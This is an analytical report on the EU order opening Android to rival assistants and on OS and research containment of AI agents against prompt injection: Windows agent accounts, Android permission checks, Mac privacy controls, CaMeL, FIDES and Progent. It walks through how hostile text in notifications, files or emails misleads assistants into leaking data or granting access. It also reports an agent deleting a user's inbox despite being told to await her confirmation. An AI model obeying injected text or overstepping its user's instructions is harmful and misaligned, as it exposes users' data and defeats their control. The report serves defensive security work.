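Google may require assistants to meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity before they can use the five features marked "yes" in the table. The European Commission presents this as an exception for sensitive features and forbids Google to add commercial conditions. Google must publish draft terms for comment by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. It must accept applications from that day, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. A developer who applied immediately could have an answer about two months before the main deadline.

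The Commission says Google and independent third parties will certify assistants, but according to Wolters Kluwer, the measures leave Google with a great deal of control. Google, or a certifying body it has approved, assesses each applicant. Google can revoke a certificate, and it appoints the body that hears appeals.

Google may require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what a user intends, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. It may also require the developer to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and to have procedures for monitoring how well its assistant resists attack. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold. Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant based on a "consistent body of evidence" that its practices could cause users severe and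 immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures don't specify how strong this evidence must be, and that Google's automated tools for disabling apps have flagged harmless ones before.

The main protection for rivals is that the conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory. If Google required rival assistants to resist 99 per cent of attacks in a test, and Gemini resisted only 95 per cent, Google would be holding rivals to a higher standard than its own product. But rivals could prove this only if somebody gave Gemini the same test and published the result. The Commission's explanation of the order doesn't say that Gemini must go through certification.

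### What changed after the April draft

The draft that the Commission had published for comment on 27 April was more explicit about equal standards. According to Apple's (2026) consultation response, the draft required that any vetting be done by an independent third party and apply "equally to all developers—including Alphabet".

| | Draft, April 2026 | Decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | 1 January 2027 for most features | 1 August 2027 at the latest |
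| Vetting | By an independent third party | By Google or certifying bodies it approves, for five features |
| Technical duties | Often named the software interfaces Google must open | More often describe the result Google must achieve |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all of them | Public versions of the final report on each feature; others if the Commission asks |

Wolters Kluwer thinks the last two changes will make the order harder to enforce. Outsiders can check a documented interface's behaviour against its documentation. If Google only has to achieve a result, the Commission must test whether a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini. With fewer public reports, competitors are also less likely to spot a problem and complain.

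Even the draft gave Google some leeway. *All for One, and One for None*, an earlier Wolters Kluwer commentary, notes that phones detect wake words on a small, low-power chip with little memory. The draft accepted that the chip might limit how many assistants could listen at once, but set no minimum number. Google may also argue that it can't control what other manufacturers do with Android. It argued this when the same law required phones to offer a choice of browser and search engine, and full compliance came about a year late.

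The certification regime is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 order to Apple about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. In that order, the Commission said a gatekeeper could not be left to decide who benefits from Article 6(7), and it rejected trust as a reason to refuse access because nobody outside the company can verify it. Several of the conditions Google is allowed to set concern the developer's reliability, which is close to trust. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than connected devices. That distinction would be reasonable, since a stranger's message could make an assistant, unlike a pair of headphones, forward someone's email. It justifies having a test for assistants, but it doesn't explain why Google should run it.

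### Equal access or weaker vetting

In its case for the order, the Commission notes that about 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device, and that the functions that make an assistant most useful are "almost exclusively available to Gemini". A rival that can't see the screen or act in other apps will seem worse even if its model is better. In response to safety concerns, the Commission points to user consent, the certification of assistants for sensitive features, and the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws, which still apply.

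Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants "already safely access Android's capabilities", and that phone makers play a key part in vetting them. It says the order will give outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions without these safeguards". Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google says Android is already open to other services.

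The two sides are partly describing the same facts. An assistant can get deep access if a phone maker builds it into its devices, as happened with ByteDance's assistant on the ZTE phone, but not if the user installs it later. Google treats the phone maker's decision as a security check, but a rival also has to negotiate a deal with every manufacturer. Google doesn't say in its statement what phone makers examine or how many unsafe assistants they have turned away, so the statement gives no basis for judging how much protection would be lost.

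It also omits that Google can set conditions for the use of simulated input, function calls and the other restricted features, and can refuse applicants and suspend assistants. The claim that outside apps will get these permissions without safeguards is therefore too strong, though phone makers will no longer have a say in which assistants qualify.

Scott Morton, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, supports intervention to protect competition. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other way to reach them. She compares Gemini's privileges to Google's exclusive distribution deals for search, which an American court found had illegally preserved its monopoly. She argues that by the time courts act, one company may already have won the market. She acknowledges that several strong companies now compete in AI, so she is making a prediction, not claiming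 that Google has already shut them out. She wrote before the final decision and did not assess the certification regime it adopted.

On privacy, Scott Morton argues that users are asking for assistants that read their email and check their bank balance, and that gatekeepers can set standards for outside companies. The second argument is stronger, because people can want a service without understanding what it may do with their data. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from the European think tank network EPICENTER, proposed a similar compromise in April. All developers would get ordinary app-level access, but deep system access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The final order also divides access into levels but gives Google more control over the certificates.

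### Which risks come from having more assistants

Apple made the fullest security case against the April draft. It has a stake in the outcome because Article 6(7) also covers the iPhone, and it has held back its new Siri in the EU, blaming the same law. Its evidence still deserves attention, but much of it concerns dangers that exist even when only Gemini has these permissions.

Apple's evidence supports limiting what any assistant can do, but gives no reason to limit only Google's competitors. The clearest example is prompt injection, which succeeded against all 13 leading models tested in a March 2026 study that Apple cites. Apple also describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her confirmation. Neither kind of failure depends on who made the assistant, and the notification flaw in Gemini shows that Google's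 own product is vulnerable too. Apple's argument about consent, which draws on Wu and colleagues' finding that people often share data a task doesn't need, also applies to any assistant.

Admitting more companies creates a risk that some may be dishonest. Apple lists several programs that stole from Android users by abusing permissions to read the screen, draw over other apps or simulate taps. One of them, in 2022, targeted more than 1,000 banking apps. These cases are good evidence that criminals want such access and can persuade people to grant it, so consent alone would be a poor safeguard. They don't show that a certified assistant would behave the same way, since the thieves used routes that Android already offered. Apple said the draft relied on consent alone, but acknowledged in its response that the draft allowed independent vetting.

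An honest company's assistant may also be easier or harder to mislead than Gemini. In the Gray Swan tests that Anthropic published in September, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks better than most of its competitors but less well than Claude Fable 5.1. Although those tests didn't give the models the permissions of a real Android phone, the differences suggest that opening Android could make some users safer and others less safe, depending on which assistant they install. This variation is also the best argument for certifying assistants against a measured standard.

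The risk to each user depends on how many assistants they authorise, not on how many exist. If each assistant had an independent 1 per cent chance of being seriously compromised in a year, someone using three would face a risk of about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance. Someone who switches from Gemini to another assistant still has only one, but the order also lets people run several at once, and each may send data to a different company's servers. That affects friends and colleagues whose messages are on the phone and who have no say in how many assistants its owner uses. However, an attack written for one assistant may fail against another, so a more varied market could reduce the number of people harmed by a single flaw. No study has measured either effect, because the features will not open until 2027.

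The list of restricted features omits those about which Apple's warnings are most persuasive. Live input from the microphone, camera and screen does not require certification, although Apple describes these as the basic components of spyware. Starting an assistant from the home button does not require it either, and the draft combined this with a screenshot and the ability to display content over the current app. Apple warned that a hostile app started this way inside a banking app could cover it with a false login page. Google can still propose integrity measures for these features, but it would have to justify them as strictly necessary. Rivals face the same consent conditions as Google, which provides a useful test of Google's own warnings. If Google believes that continuous microphone access calls for a stark warning or regular reminders, it can show them for Gemini too.

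Apple proposes that outside assistants never receive the most sensitive access. They would send their requests to an agent built into the operating system, which would decide what data to release, check the proposed action and ask the user to confirm it where necessary. This would keep raw screen contents and sensor feeds away from companies the user knows little about. It would do less against prompt injection, because a misled assistant could send the built-in agent a request that looked legitimate. It would also leave every competitor dependent on a rival's agent, the problem the Commission set out to solve.

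### Google's appeal

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had challenged both orders at the EU's court in Luxembourg. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Most of his quoted objections were about search histories.

Under EU law, challenging an order in court doesn't suspend it unless the court grants interim measures. Google also requested interim measures, but its spokesperson justified the request only by saying that sharing search data could harm privacy, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports. Google therefore seems to have been willing to let the Android timetable continue while the court considers the case. In early December 2026,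 the timetable's first certification deadline was less than two months away, with the draft terms due on 1 February.

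## Containment built into Windows, Android and Apple systems

Containment means limits, enforced outside the model, on what an assistant can reach or do even after someone has misled it. Microsoft bases these limits on a separate Windows account for each agent. Google controls which apps an Android assistant may call and confines the assistant's taps to a virtual screen. Apple relies on the Mac's existing permission system, and in autumn 2026 it began narrowing the two broadest permissions.

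Most public knowledge of these designs comes from the companies' documents and, for Android, from published source code. These sources are evidence of what engineers intended and, where the code is public, of what they built, but they can't show how well a limit holds under attack. Google reported in June 2025 that Gemini's new defences were robust, and within eight weeks a SafeBreach researcher got past them.

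### A separate account on the Windows PC

Windows programs conventionally run under the user's account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate account for Copilot Actions, an experimental feature in which Copilot clicks, types and scrolls through apps and works on files stored on the PC. The agent's account is a standard one without administrator rights. The owner shares files with the agent much as they would with another user of the PC, and the usual separation between accounts keeps it out of the owner's private files.

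The agent works in an "agent workspace", a second Windows session with its own desktop. It can operate apps there while the owner does something else, and it has only a limited view of what the owner is doing. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page last revised that December, each agent has its own workspace and permissions, so sharing a folder with one agent doesn't give other agents access. Each agent also runs under its own account, so Windows can distinguish its actions from the owner's, which should help show which of them deleted a missing folder.

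Microsoft also requires that an agent never hold permissions beyond those of the user who started it. This is the same intersection rule, and it likewise doesn't account for hostile messages. The agent also starts with far fewer rights than the user, which is the more useful protection.

Those rights can then grow, mainly through access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on let agents request access to all six, and the owner could revoke access only by turning the feature off. In the preview current in December 2025, Windows asks the owner first, and the owner can set each agent to "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". The setting covers all six folders together, so someone who gives an agent access to sort holiday photos also gives it access to their documents. Access lets the agent both read and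 write files.

Many people keep most of their important files in those folders, and Downloads also contains files from strangers. A single "Allow Always" can therefore give an agent access to both private data and untrusted text, two of the three ingredients Willison warned about.

By default, the agent can use any app installed for all users of the PC and open any folder that every signed-in account can open, such as the public user profile. An owner can reduce the number of apps available to the agent by installing apps only for particular accounts. The agent cannot open the rest of the owner's profile, where Windows programs usually keep their settings and saved logins. Microsoft describes no limit on the internet addresses an agent in the workspace may contact.

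Microsoft's stated principles go further than the controls it describes. They call for users to approve every query for their data and every action, for privileges that expire, and for logs that reveal tampering. But the "Allow Always" option has no stated expiry, and Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps, so Microsoft decides when to ask. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the PC.

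### Execution containers

All of this was an experimental preview at the end of 2025. The part of Microsoft's plan that has since been fully released is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software kit for developers. A developer lists the files and network destinations an agent needs, and Windows blocks everything else while the agent runs. Microsoft released an early preview of MXC in June 2026 and made it generally available in October.

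Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of container for the first preview. Process isolation confines a single running program, such as code a model has just written. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot already uses it. Session isolation, which resembles the agent workspace, runs longer jobs in a separate Windows session under a different account, isolated from the user's clipboard, windows and input devices. The first release of session isolation supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it could not yet contain an agent that works by clicking through apps.

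The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's files, and it may need to read the server's configuration to understand how the site runs. It should not change that configuration, though it might decide that doing so is the quickest way to finish. With Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), the developer can let the agent read the configuration but not write to it, so any attempt to change it should fail regardless of what the model decides. The policy is outside the agent's control, so the agent can't add to its own permissions. Mellafe Zuvic had insisted on the same condition for payment tools.

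Containers also limit where data can go, which the workspace doesn't seem to do. An agent that can contact only a company's code store can't send a document to an address a stranger supplied. The limit is weaker when the agent needs a mail service for its job, because that service will deliver to almost anyone.

MXC protects an agent only if the agent's developer adopts it or an employer requires it, and it may contain only part of the agent. In a scenario from Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the user's own session while its tool calls and generated code can run inside containers. The container then restricts what a dangerous command can do, but a flaw in the agent program itself would still expose whatever the user's account can reach.

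Some of the controls for administrators were not yet available on 9 October, when Millward (2026) reported on them in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*. Microsoft said policies for MXC would come "soon" to Intune, its service for managing company devices. It also said its identity service, Entra, would "soon" be able to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

The company also plans small virtual machines isolated by the processor's hardware, citing language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes. Stronger isolation would not prevent every accident. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a Meta director's inbox, now runs on Windows with MXC, but a container would probably not have prevented the deletion, because she had given the agent access to the inbox.

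### Declared functions and a virtual screen on Android

Android has two routes for assistants, AppFunctions for structured function calls and ComputerControl for simulated input. They have separate permissions and share no code. A developer who publishes as utzcoz read Android's public source code in March 2026 and traced how each route decides what to allow. Google may have changed details since, and some of the protections can be switched on or off in a given version.

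For AppFunctions, a service inside the operating system handles every call in the following order:

1. It confirms that the calling program is the one it claims to be.
2. It checks whether an employer's policy forbids the call.
3. It checks that the caller has the general permission for AppFunctions and a grant for the particular app it wants to use.
4. It checks that the function is switched on.
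5. It passes the request to the app, along with the caller's name and signing certificate.

The last step tells app developers which assistant is calling, which simulated taps don't. A bank's app could then refuse that assistant or allow it only to read a balance. Chinese banks objected to the Doubao phone partly because they lacked this information.

The general permission is called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. utzcoz classifies it as "normal", the level at which Android gives a permission to any app that declares it. An ordinary app from the store still can't call other apps' functions just by declaring the permission, because the code also requires the assistant to be on an approved list. The list pairs each assistant's name with its certificate, and the system can update it remotely. Google's overview does not give the permission's level, but it confirms that only a limited number of apps and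 system agents can use the whole process while the feature remains experimental.

Consent for AppFunctions applies to each pair of assistant and app. The user can allow or deny a pair, and that decision overrides any other. The phone's system software can also come with pairs the manufacturer has already allowed, and these stay allowed unless the user denies them. The user may never see a consent prompt for those pairs.

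None of these checks covers the contents of the request. Android verifies that Gemini may call a messaging app's "send" function, but leaves the app to check the recipient and the text. In Mellafe Zuvic's terms, Android gates the tool but does not authorize the particular call.

ComputerControl exposes far more, so access to it is restricted more tightly. The system grants its permission only to programs signed with certificates it already recognises. The assistant opens apps on a separate virtual display, with its own simulated touchscreen and keyboard, while the owner uses the real screen. The owner can watch a live view and take over. An assistant can't start a session while the phone is locked. However, the code includes an option to keep the virtual display unlocked, so work begun earlier could apparently continue after the owner locks the phone.

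Several of the protections counter attacks described in the accessibility research. In the stricter of two modes, a session can open only the apps the assistant named at the start, while the older mode allows almost any app. Both modes block the component that shows Android's permission dialogs, so an assistant can't press "Allow" itself. The consent screens for ComputerControl also filter out touches that arrive through another app's overlay, the technique used in the Cloak and Dagger attacks.

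The table compares the two routes in the code as it stood in March 2026.

| | AppFunctions | ComputerControl |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Assistants on an approved list | Assistants signed with a recognised certificate |
| Consent | Per pair of assistant and app; system software can grant it in advance | A prompt for a session, with "Allow", "Don't Allow" and "Always Allow" |
| Apps within reach | Those whose developers declared functions | In strict mode, the apps named at the start; otherwise almost any |
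| What the system records | Each call, kept for seven days | Which apps are under automation at the time |
| What an employer can set | A policy that can forbid calls | Nothing |

The last row is awkward for employers because they can restrict the narrower route but had no dedicated control over the broader one, which can read a whole screen and press any button on it.

Android's record of function calls is also limited. For each call, Android stores the assistant, the app, the time, the duration and the kind of interaction, such as a user's query or a scheduled task, but not the message sent or its recipient. The assistant supplies the kind of interaction, so if a stranger's text led Gemini to send a message while answering the owner's question, the entry would most likely be labeled a user's query.

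Google says in *Android's Agentic Future* that the Privacy Dashboard, a settings page, will "soon" show owners which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. That could reveal that an assistant had opened a banking app overnight, but it would help less if the assistant misused an app it used every day. While Gemini is operating an app, Android also shows a notification at the top of the screen that the owner can't dismiss.

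In the same document, Google makes firmer promises about access. Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, and can reach only the apps the user allows. Google also said that later in 2026 owners would be able to switch automation on for individual apps. For purchases, Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation", but Google doesn't explain whether code outside the model enforces this.

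Google can also change who gets this access. The European order will require it to open both routes to rival assistants by August 2027, so the approved list and the recognised certificates affect competition as well as security.

### Permission on the Mac

The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* describes several separate checks that Apple's computers apply when a program tries to access a file. Each check can only narrow what the others allow. Ordinary file permissions depend on the user's account and apply to every program. Sandboxing restricts an app to what its developer declared, although many Mac apps don't run in a sandbox. The third check is Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC), which VoiceOver's flaw let other programs bypass. It protects locations including the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive and Time Machine backups.

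An app can get access through TCC by consent, when the user accepts a prompt, or by intent, when the user does something that implies permission, such as choosing a folder when saving a file. Access by intent works much like a capability, because the user's choice both names the location and grants the right to use it. Like a capability, it is also hard to revoke. Tsai's *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access* relays a finding that such access persists after the app quits, until the user resets the Mac's privacy permissions and restarts.

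Inferring permission from a user's actions works less well when an assistant takes spoken requests. A user who says "Find last year's tax return and send it to my accountant" hasn't selected the file in a window, so the assistant needs standing access to search for it.

For a tool without windows, TCC applies the privacy settings of the app responsible for starting it. A command run in Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, therefore uses Terminal's settings. Many coding agents run in Terminal, so someone who gave it wide access years ago for a backup script has also given that access to any agent they now start there. The user sees no permission prompt from the agent, which may not even be listed in the settings. Miller and colleagues criticised this kind of ambient authority.

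Apple made several of these boundaries stricter in macOS 27, codenamed Golden Gate. When a program tried to read data belonging to another developer's app, earlier versions showed a prompt that a hurried user could approve with one click. Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that the system now refuses access, and the user has to go into settings to allow it. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a developer who found that Apple had also moved the database of the user's privacy decisions so that a program with access to the whole disk can't rewrite them.

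In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer said that macOS 27 no longer lets administrators use the older kind of configuration profile to grant an app control over other apps. They have to use Apple's newer device management system instead.

### Siri's way into apps

Siri reaches other apps mainly through App Intents, Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions. A developer declares an action, such as creating a note, and describes the information it needs. The developer can require the owner to unlock the device or confirm the action before it runs.

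This arrangement limits Siri to the actions that another company's app offers it, but not to the information in that app, because the index of the owner's content that Sullivan described draws on mail, messages and photos together. A harmless action such as sending a message can therefore include information Siri took from a different app.

Siri also doesn't go through the permission process that applies to outside assistants. Viticci (2026) points out in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that Siri has access comparable to Full Disk Access, the Mac's widest file permission, but doesn't appear in the list of apps that hold it. He has some sympathy for critics who find it convenient for Apple to discourage people from giving its competitors the same access.

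### Narrowing Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access switches off most of TCC's protection for files. Apple created it so that programs such as backup software could copy everything. In early October 2026, Apple announced that it would add controls because some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, emails, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk. It gave no date or details at the time. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple expected more capable and autonomous agents to make the problem worse. Apple also mentioned that an app can read messages from the people a user talks to without asking those people.

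In the second test version of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, the Mac suggests choosing particular folders when an owner adds an app to the Full Disk Access list. According to Tsai's *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026), an owner who still wants to grant full access must click a red button for each type of data at risk, then turn the access on and enter their password. A red stop sign stays beside the app's name in another part of the settings.

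Apple split a second permission in macOS 27.3. In macOS 27.2, a single switch let an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). The new version separates this into Accessibility, for tools that serve disabled people, and "System & App Protection Override", for automation. Under the override permission, an owner can let an agent control Mail but not Messages. Owners can also make an app ask each time it needs access.

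The split addresses a problem that Fratantonio and colleagues' proposal left open: how to restrain hostile programs without disabling specialised assistive tools. Developers of such tools can apply to Apple for an "entitlement", a special right attached to the app, that keeps the old, simpler process for new users. Apple therefore decides which tools count as assistive. It said known apps would keep the old process without applying (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*).

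It is unclear how well people will understand the new settings. In *System & App Protection Override*, Tsai (2026), a software developer, describes trying them and finding several parts confusing. The Accessibility page still warned that apps could "control apps as if they were you", while another page used "control" to mean something else. Early testers also complained about the new menu-bar indicator, which appears while one app controls another, and could find no way to dismiss it. People who see the indicator all day because of a program that arranges their windows may stop noticing it when an agent triggers it.

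The sequence of red buttons appears when someone grants full access, which most people will rarely do. Studies of consent prompts suggest that warnings work better when they are rare than when they interrupt every task, as the "ask every time" option risks doing.

The first version had two gaps. Permissions that users had already granted stayed in force, so anyone who had given an agent access to the whole disk before the update would still be exposed after it. Apps also could not request the specific folders they needed, so they had to give users written instructions for changing the settings. Apple has moved to close the second gap with a feature called Private Folders, which lets an app request specific sensitive folders, as Pandey (2026) reported on 4 December in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. All of these changes were still in testing that day.

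### The hostile message on each system

Suppose again that an assistant reads a stranger's text, mistakes part of it for an instruction and acts on it. On the Android phone, the text is one of the waiting notifications. On Windows, it might be in a file in Downloads that the owner has asked Copilot to summarise. On the Mac, it might be in an email that an outside company's agent is sorting. The table is based on two assumptions: that each system works as designed, and that the Mac's owner has used the test version of macOS 27.3 to limit the agent to chosen apps and folders.

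| What the stranger attempts | Windows agent workspace | Gemini on Android | Outside agent on a Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wider permissions | Ruled out for administrator rights | Ruled out through Android's permission dialogs | Needs the owner's password |
| Read files the owner didn't share | Ruled out, except in folders open to every account | Ruled out by the sandbox, unless an app displays or returns them | Ruled out for protected folders |
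| Damage files the owner did share | Possible in the six folders | Possible where an app offers it | Possible in the chosen folders |
| Buy something | Copilot may ask first | Gemini should ask first | Depends on the agent's maker |
| Send private text to an outsider | Possible if the agent can use a mail or messaging service | Possible through a messaging app | Possible through Mail |

The designs help most in the top two rows. A misled Copilot can't install software for the whole PC or open the part of the user profile where a browser stores saved logins. Gemini can't grant itself a new permission. These limits don't depend on the model detecting a problem or the owner reading a prompt at the right moment.

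Much of what happens in the middle rows depends on permission prompts. If the assistant requests access to the folders again while summarising one download, a Windows owner who chose "Ask every time" can question the request, but one who chose "Allow Always" won't see it. On Android, if the stranger's text leads Gemini to open an app it hasn't operated before, the owner should see a request, unless an earlier "Always Allow" covers it. A request by function call may produce no prompt if the manufacturer granted that pair in advance.

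Limiting an agent to a single app offers only partial protection. If a Mac owner lets an agent control only Mail, the agent can't control Messages, Photos or the browser. But Mail alone has all three parts of Willison's combination, because it contains private data, receives text from strangers and can send anything to anyone. The agent could forward a bank letter without using another app.

When Siri or Gemini answers a question about the owner's messages, it may both read them and send a reply, because the owner wants it to do both. On Android, a reply would pass every check in the AppFunctions sequence. On an iPhone, the outcome would depend on whether Siri showed the owner the message and its recipient before sending it, and whether the owner looked at them.

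Microsoft and Google also try to catch hostile text before it does harm. Microsoft says its antivirus program, Defender, scans for prompt injection, and Google says it is building new safeguards against it into Android. A scanner can miss an attack that is worded in a new way, and the permissions described here would then let the message go out.

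## Containment designs tested by researchers

Phone and computer makers mostly limit which apps and files an assistant can reach. Researchers have built stricter designs that also limit what a stranger's text can make an assistant do with that access. They assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, so they use ordinary code to allow or block each action. That code can also block legitimate tasks, sometimes a large share of them.

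### Planning before reading

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. One plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text. The other reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working system built on this idea. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it handles a request:

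1. The planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program containing every tool call the task may need, including alternatives for different results.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
3. If the task involves understanding or summarising outside text, the program passes the text to the second, "quarantined" model and stores its answer in another variable.
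4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy. A policy might forbid emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

The planning model finishes the program before any outside text arrives. That text can affect which of the planned alternatives runs, but it can't add an action. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity. The "capabilities" in CaMeL are permission labels that travel with the data, not references that open a resource.

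In the earlier example, a phone has a stranger's hostile message among its notifications. If the owner asks only whether anything needs a reply, the program fetches the notifications, has the quarantined model pick out those that need an answer, and displays the result. The program contains no call that sends anything, so the stranger can't obtain the owner's bank alerts. The hostile text can still distort the displayed answer, perhaps by hiding a friend's urgent question.

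Suppose the owner then says, "Answer anyone who's asking about Saturday's party." Now the program has to send messages.

1. The planning model writes a program that gives all the notifications and the party's calendar entry to the quarantined model. That model picks out the questions about the party and drafts answers, and the program sends each answer to the person who asked.
2. The interpreter fetches the data and labels it. Only the owner may read the bank alert, while the guests may read the calendar entry.
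3. The stranger's text misleads the quarantined model into treating it as a question about the party and drafting an "answer" that quotes the bank alert.
4. When the program tries to send the draft, the interpreter finds that it drew on the bank alert, which the stranger may not read. It blocks the message.

The same check would block an honest answer to a guest, because that draft also drew on all the notifications. A better program would give the quarantined model one message at a time, along with the calendar entry. The guest would then get an answer, and the draft for the stranger could not include the bank alert.

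Without a policy on who may read which data, the interpreter would have sent the bank alert, because the plan included sending an answer. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) demonstrates a related problem in a smart-home scenario. A homeowner asked CaMeL to give their daughter access to the house using the ID in a recent message. Hostile text in the message made the quarantined model extract a different ID, so the planned action gave the attacker access instead. A policy could require the ID to come from a trusted source, but the homeowner had chosen the message as the source.

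CaMeL's protection also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planning model reads that text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without data policies, so their results measure only the effect of the fixed plan. They used a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which several agents share the work. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. In a separate test of 112 professional tasks with no attacker, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

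*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested newly written attacks and found a similar trade-off between security and task completion. With no defence, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5 per cent, but the agent using it completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses another model to look for attacks, 7.5 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90 per cent of its tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit a set of only 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor.

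### Deciding one step at a time

A fixed program suits tasks whose steps the planning model can list in advance, but most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system for such agents that tracks how outside text could have influenced each choice.

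FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, a summary of both may go only to

{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}.

The system uses these labels as follows:

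1. Before the task starts, someone labels the sources of data and sets a policy for each tool. The user's request counts as trusted.
2. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
3. If the planning model needs to know something about the text, it can put a question to a quarantined model and limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
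4. The planning model may also open the variable and read the text, but FIDES then treats its later choices as untrusted.
5. Before a consequential action, code checks that untrusted text didn't influence the choice of action. Before data leaves, code checks that every recipient may read it.

The restricted answers let the agent handle some tasks that depend on what a message says. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model receives only "yes" or "no". The quarantined model extracts the date and names, which go into the calendar without the planning model reading them. A policy has to allow the untrusted yes-or-no answer to affect the plan. A stranger could still put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox.

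FIDES guarantees only that data doesn't flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. An observer could still infer information from the agent's actions. For instance, someone who sees a new meeting learns that an email asked for it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. The share of tasks completed, averaged over the benchmark's four settings, fell from 84 to 50 per cent. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent was working under the same kind of policies. They also labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, and nobody labelling data on a real phone would have a list of the attacks to come. The main test left out the yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show how well they work.

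Other researchers restrict the agent's actions without tracking its data. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a policy lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may give them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

1. A language model reads only the user's request and writes the first policy. It permits a search for Alice's email and nothing else.
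2. Code compares every proposed action with the policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't list.
3. After the agent reads the to-do list, the language model proposes a new policy that also permits reading recent emails and posting a summary to the user's Slack account.
4. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, determines whether the new policy permits anything the old one didn't. If it does, the change needs approval. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect at once.
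5. One of the recent emails contains hostile text that asks for the whole inbox. Even if the text persuades the language model to propose permission to send email, the solver flags the addition.

If A(P) is the set of actions that policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The agent's permissions can shrink without approval but can grow only with it. This guarantee depends on an honest request, a sound initial policy and careful approval of any additions. It doesn't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as writing a misleading summary.

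With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB, with little change in completed tasks. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every addition to the policy to represent a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the low rates depended on the policies that the language model wrote. The first policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When people reviewed the first policy and every later addition, no attack succeeded.

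### Passing work to another agent

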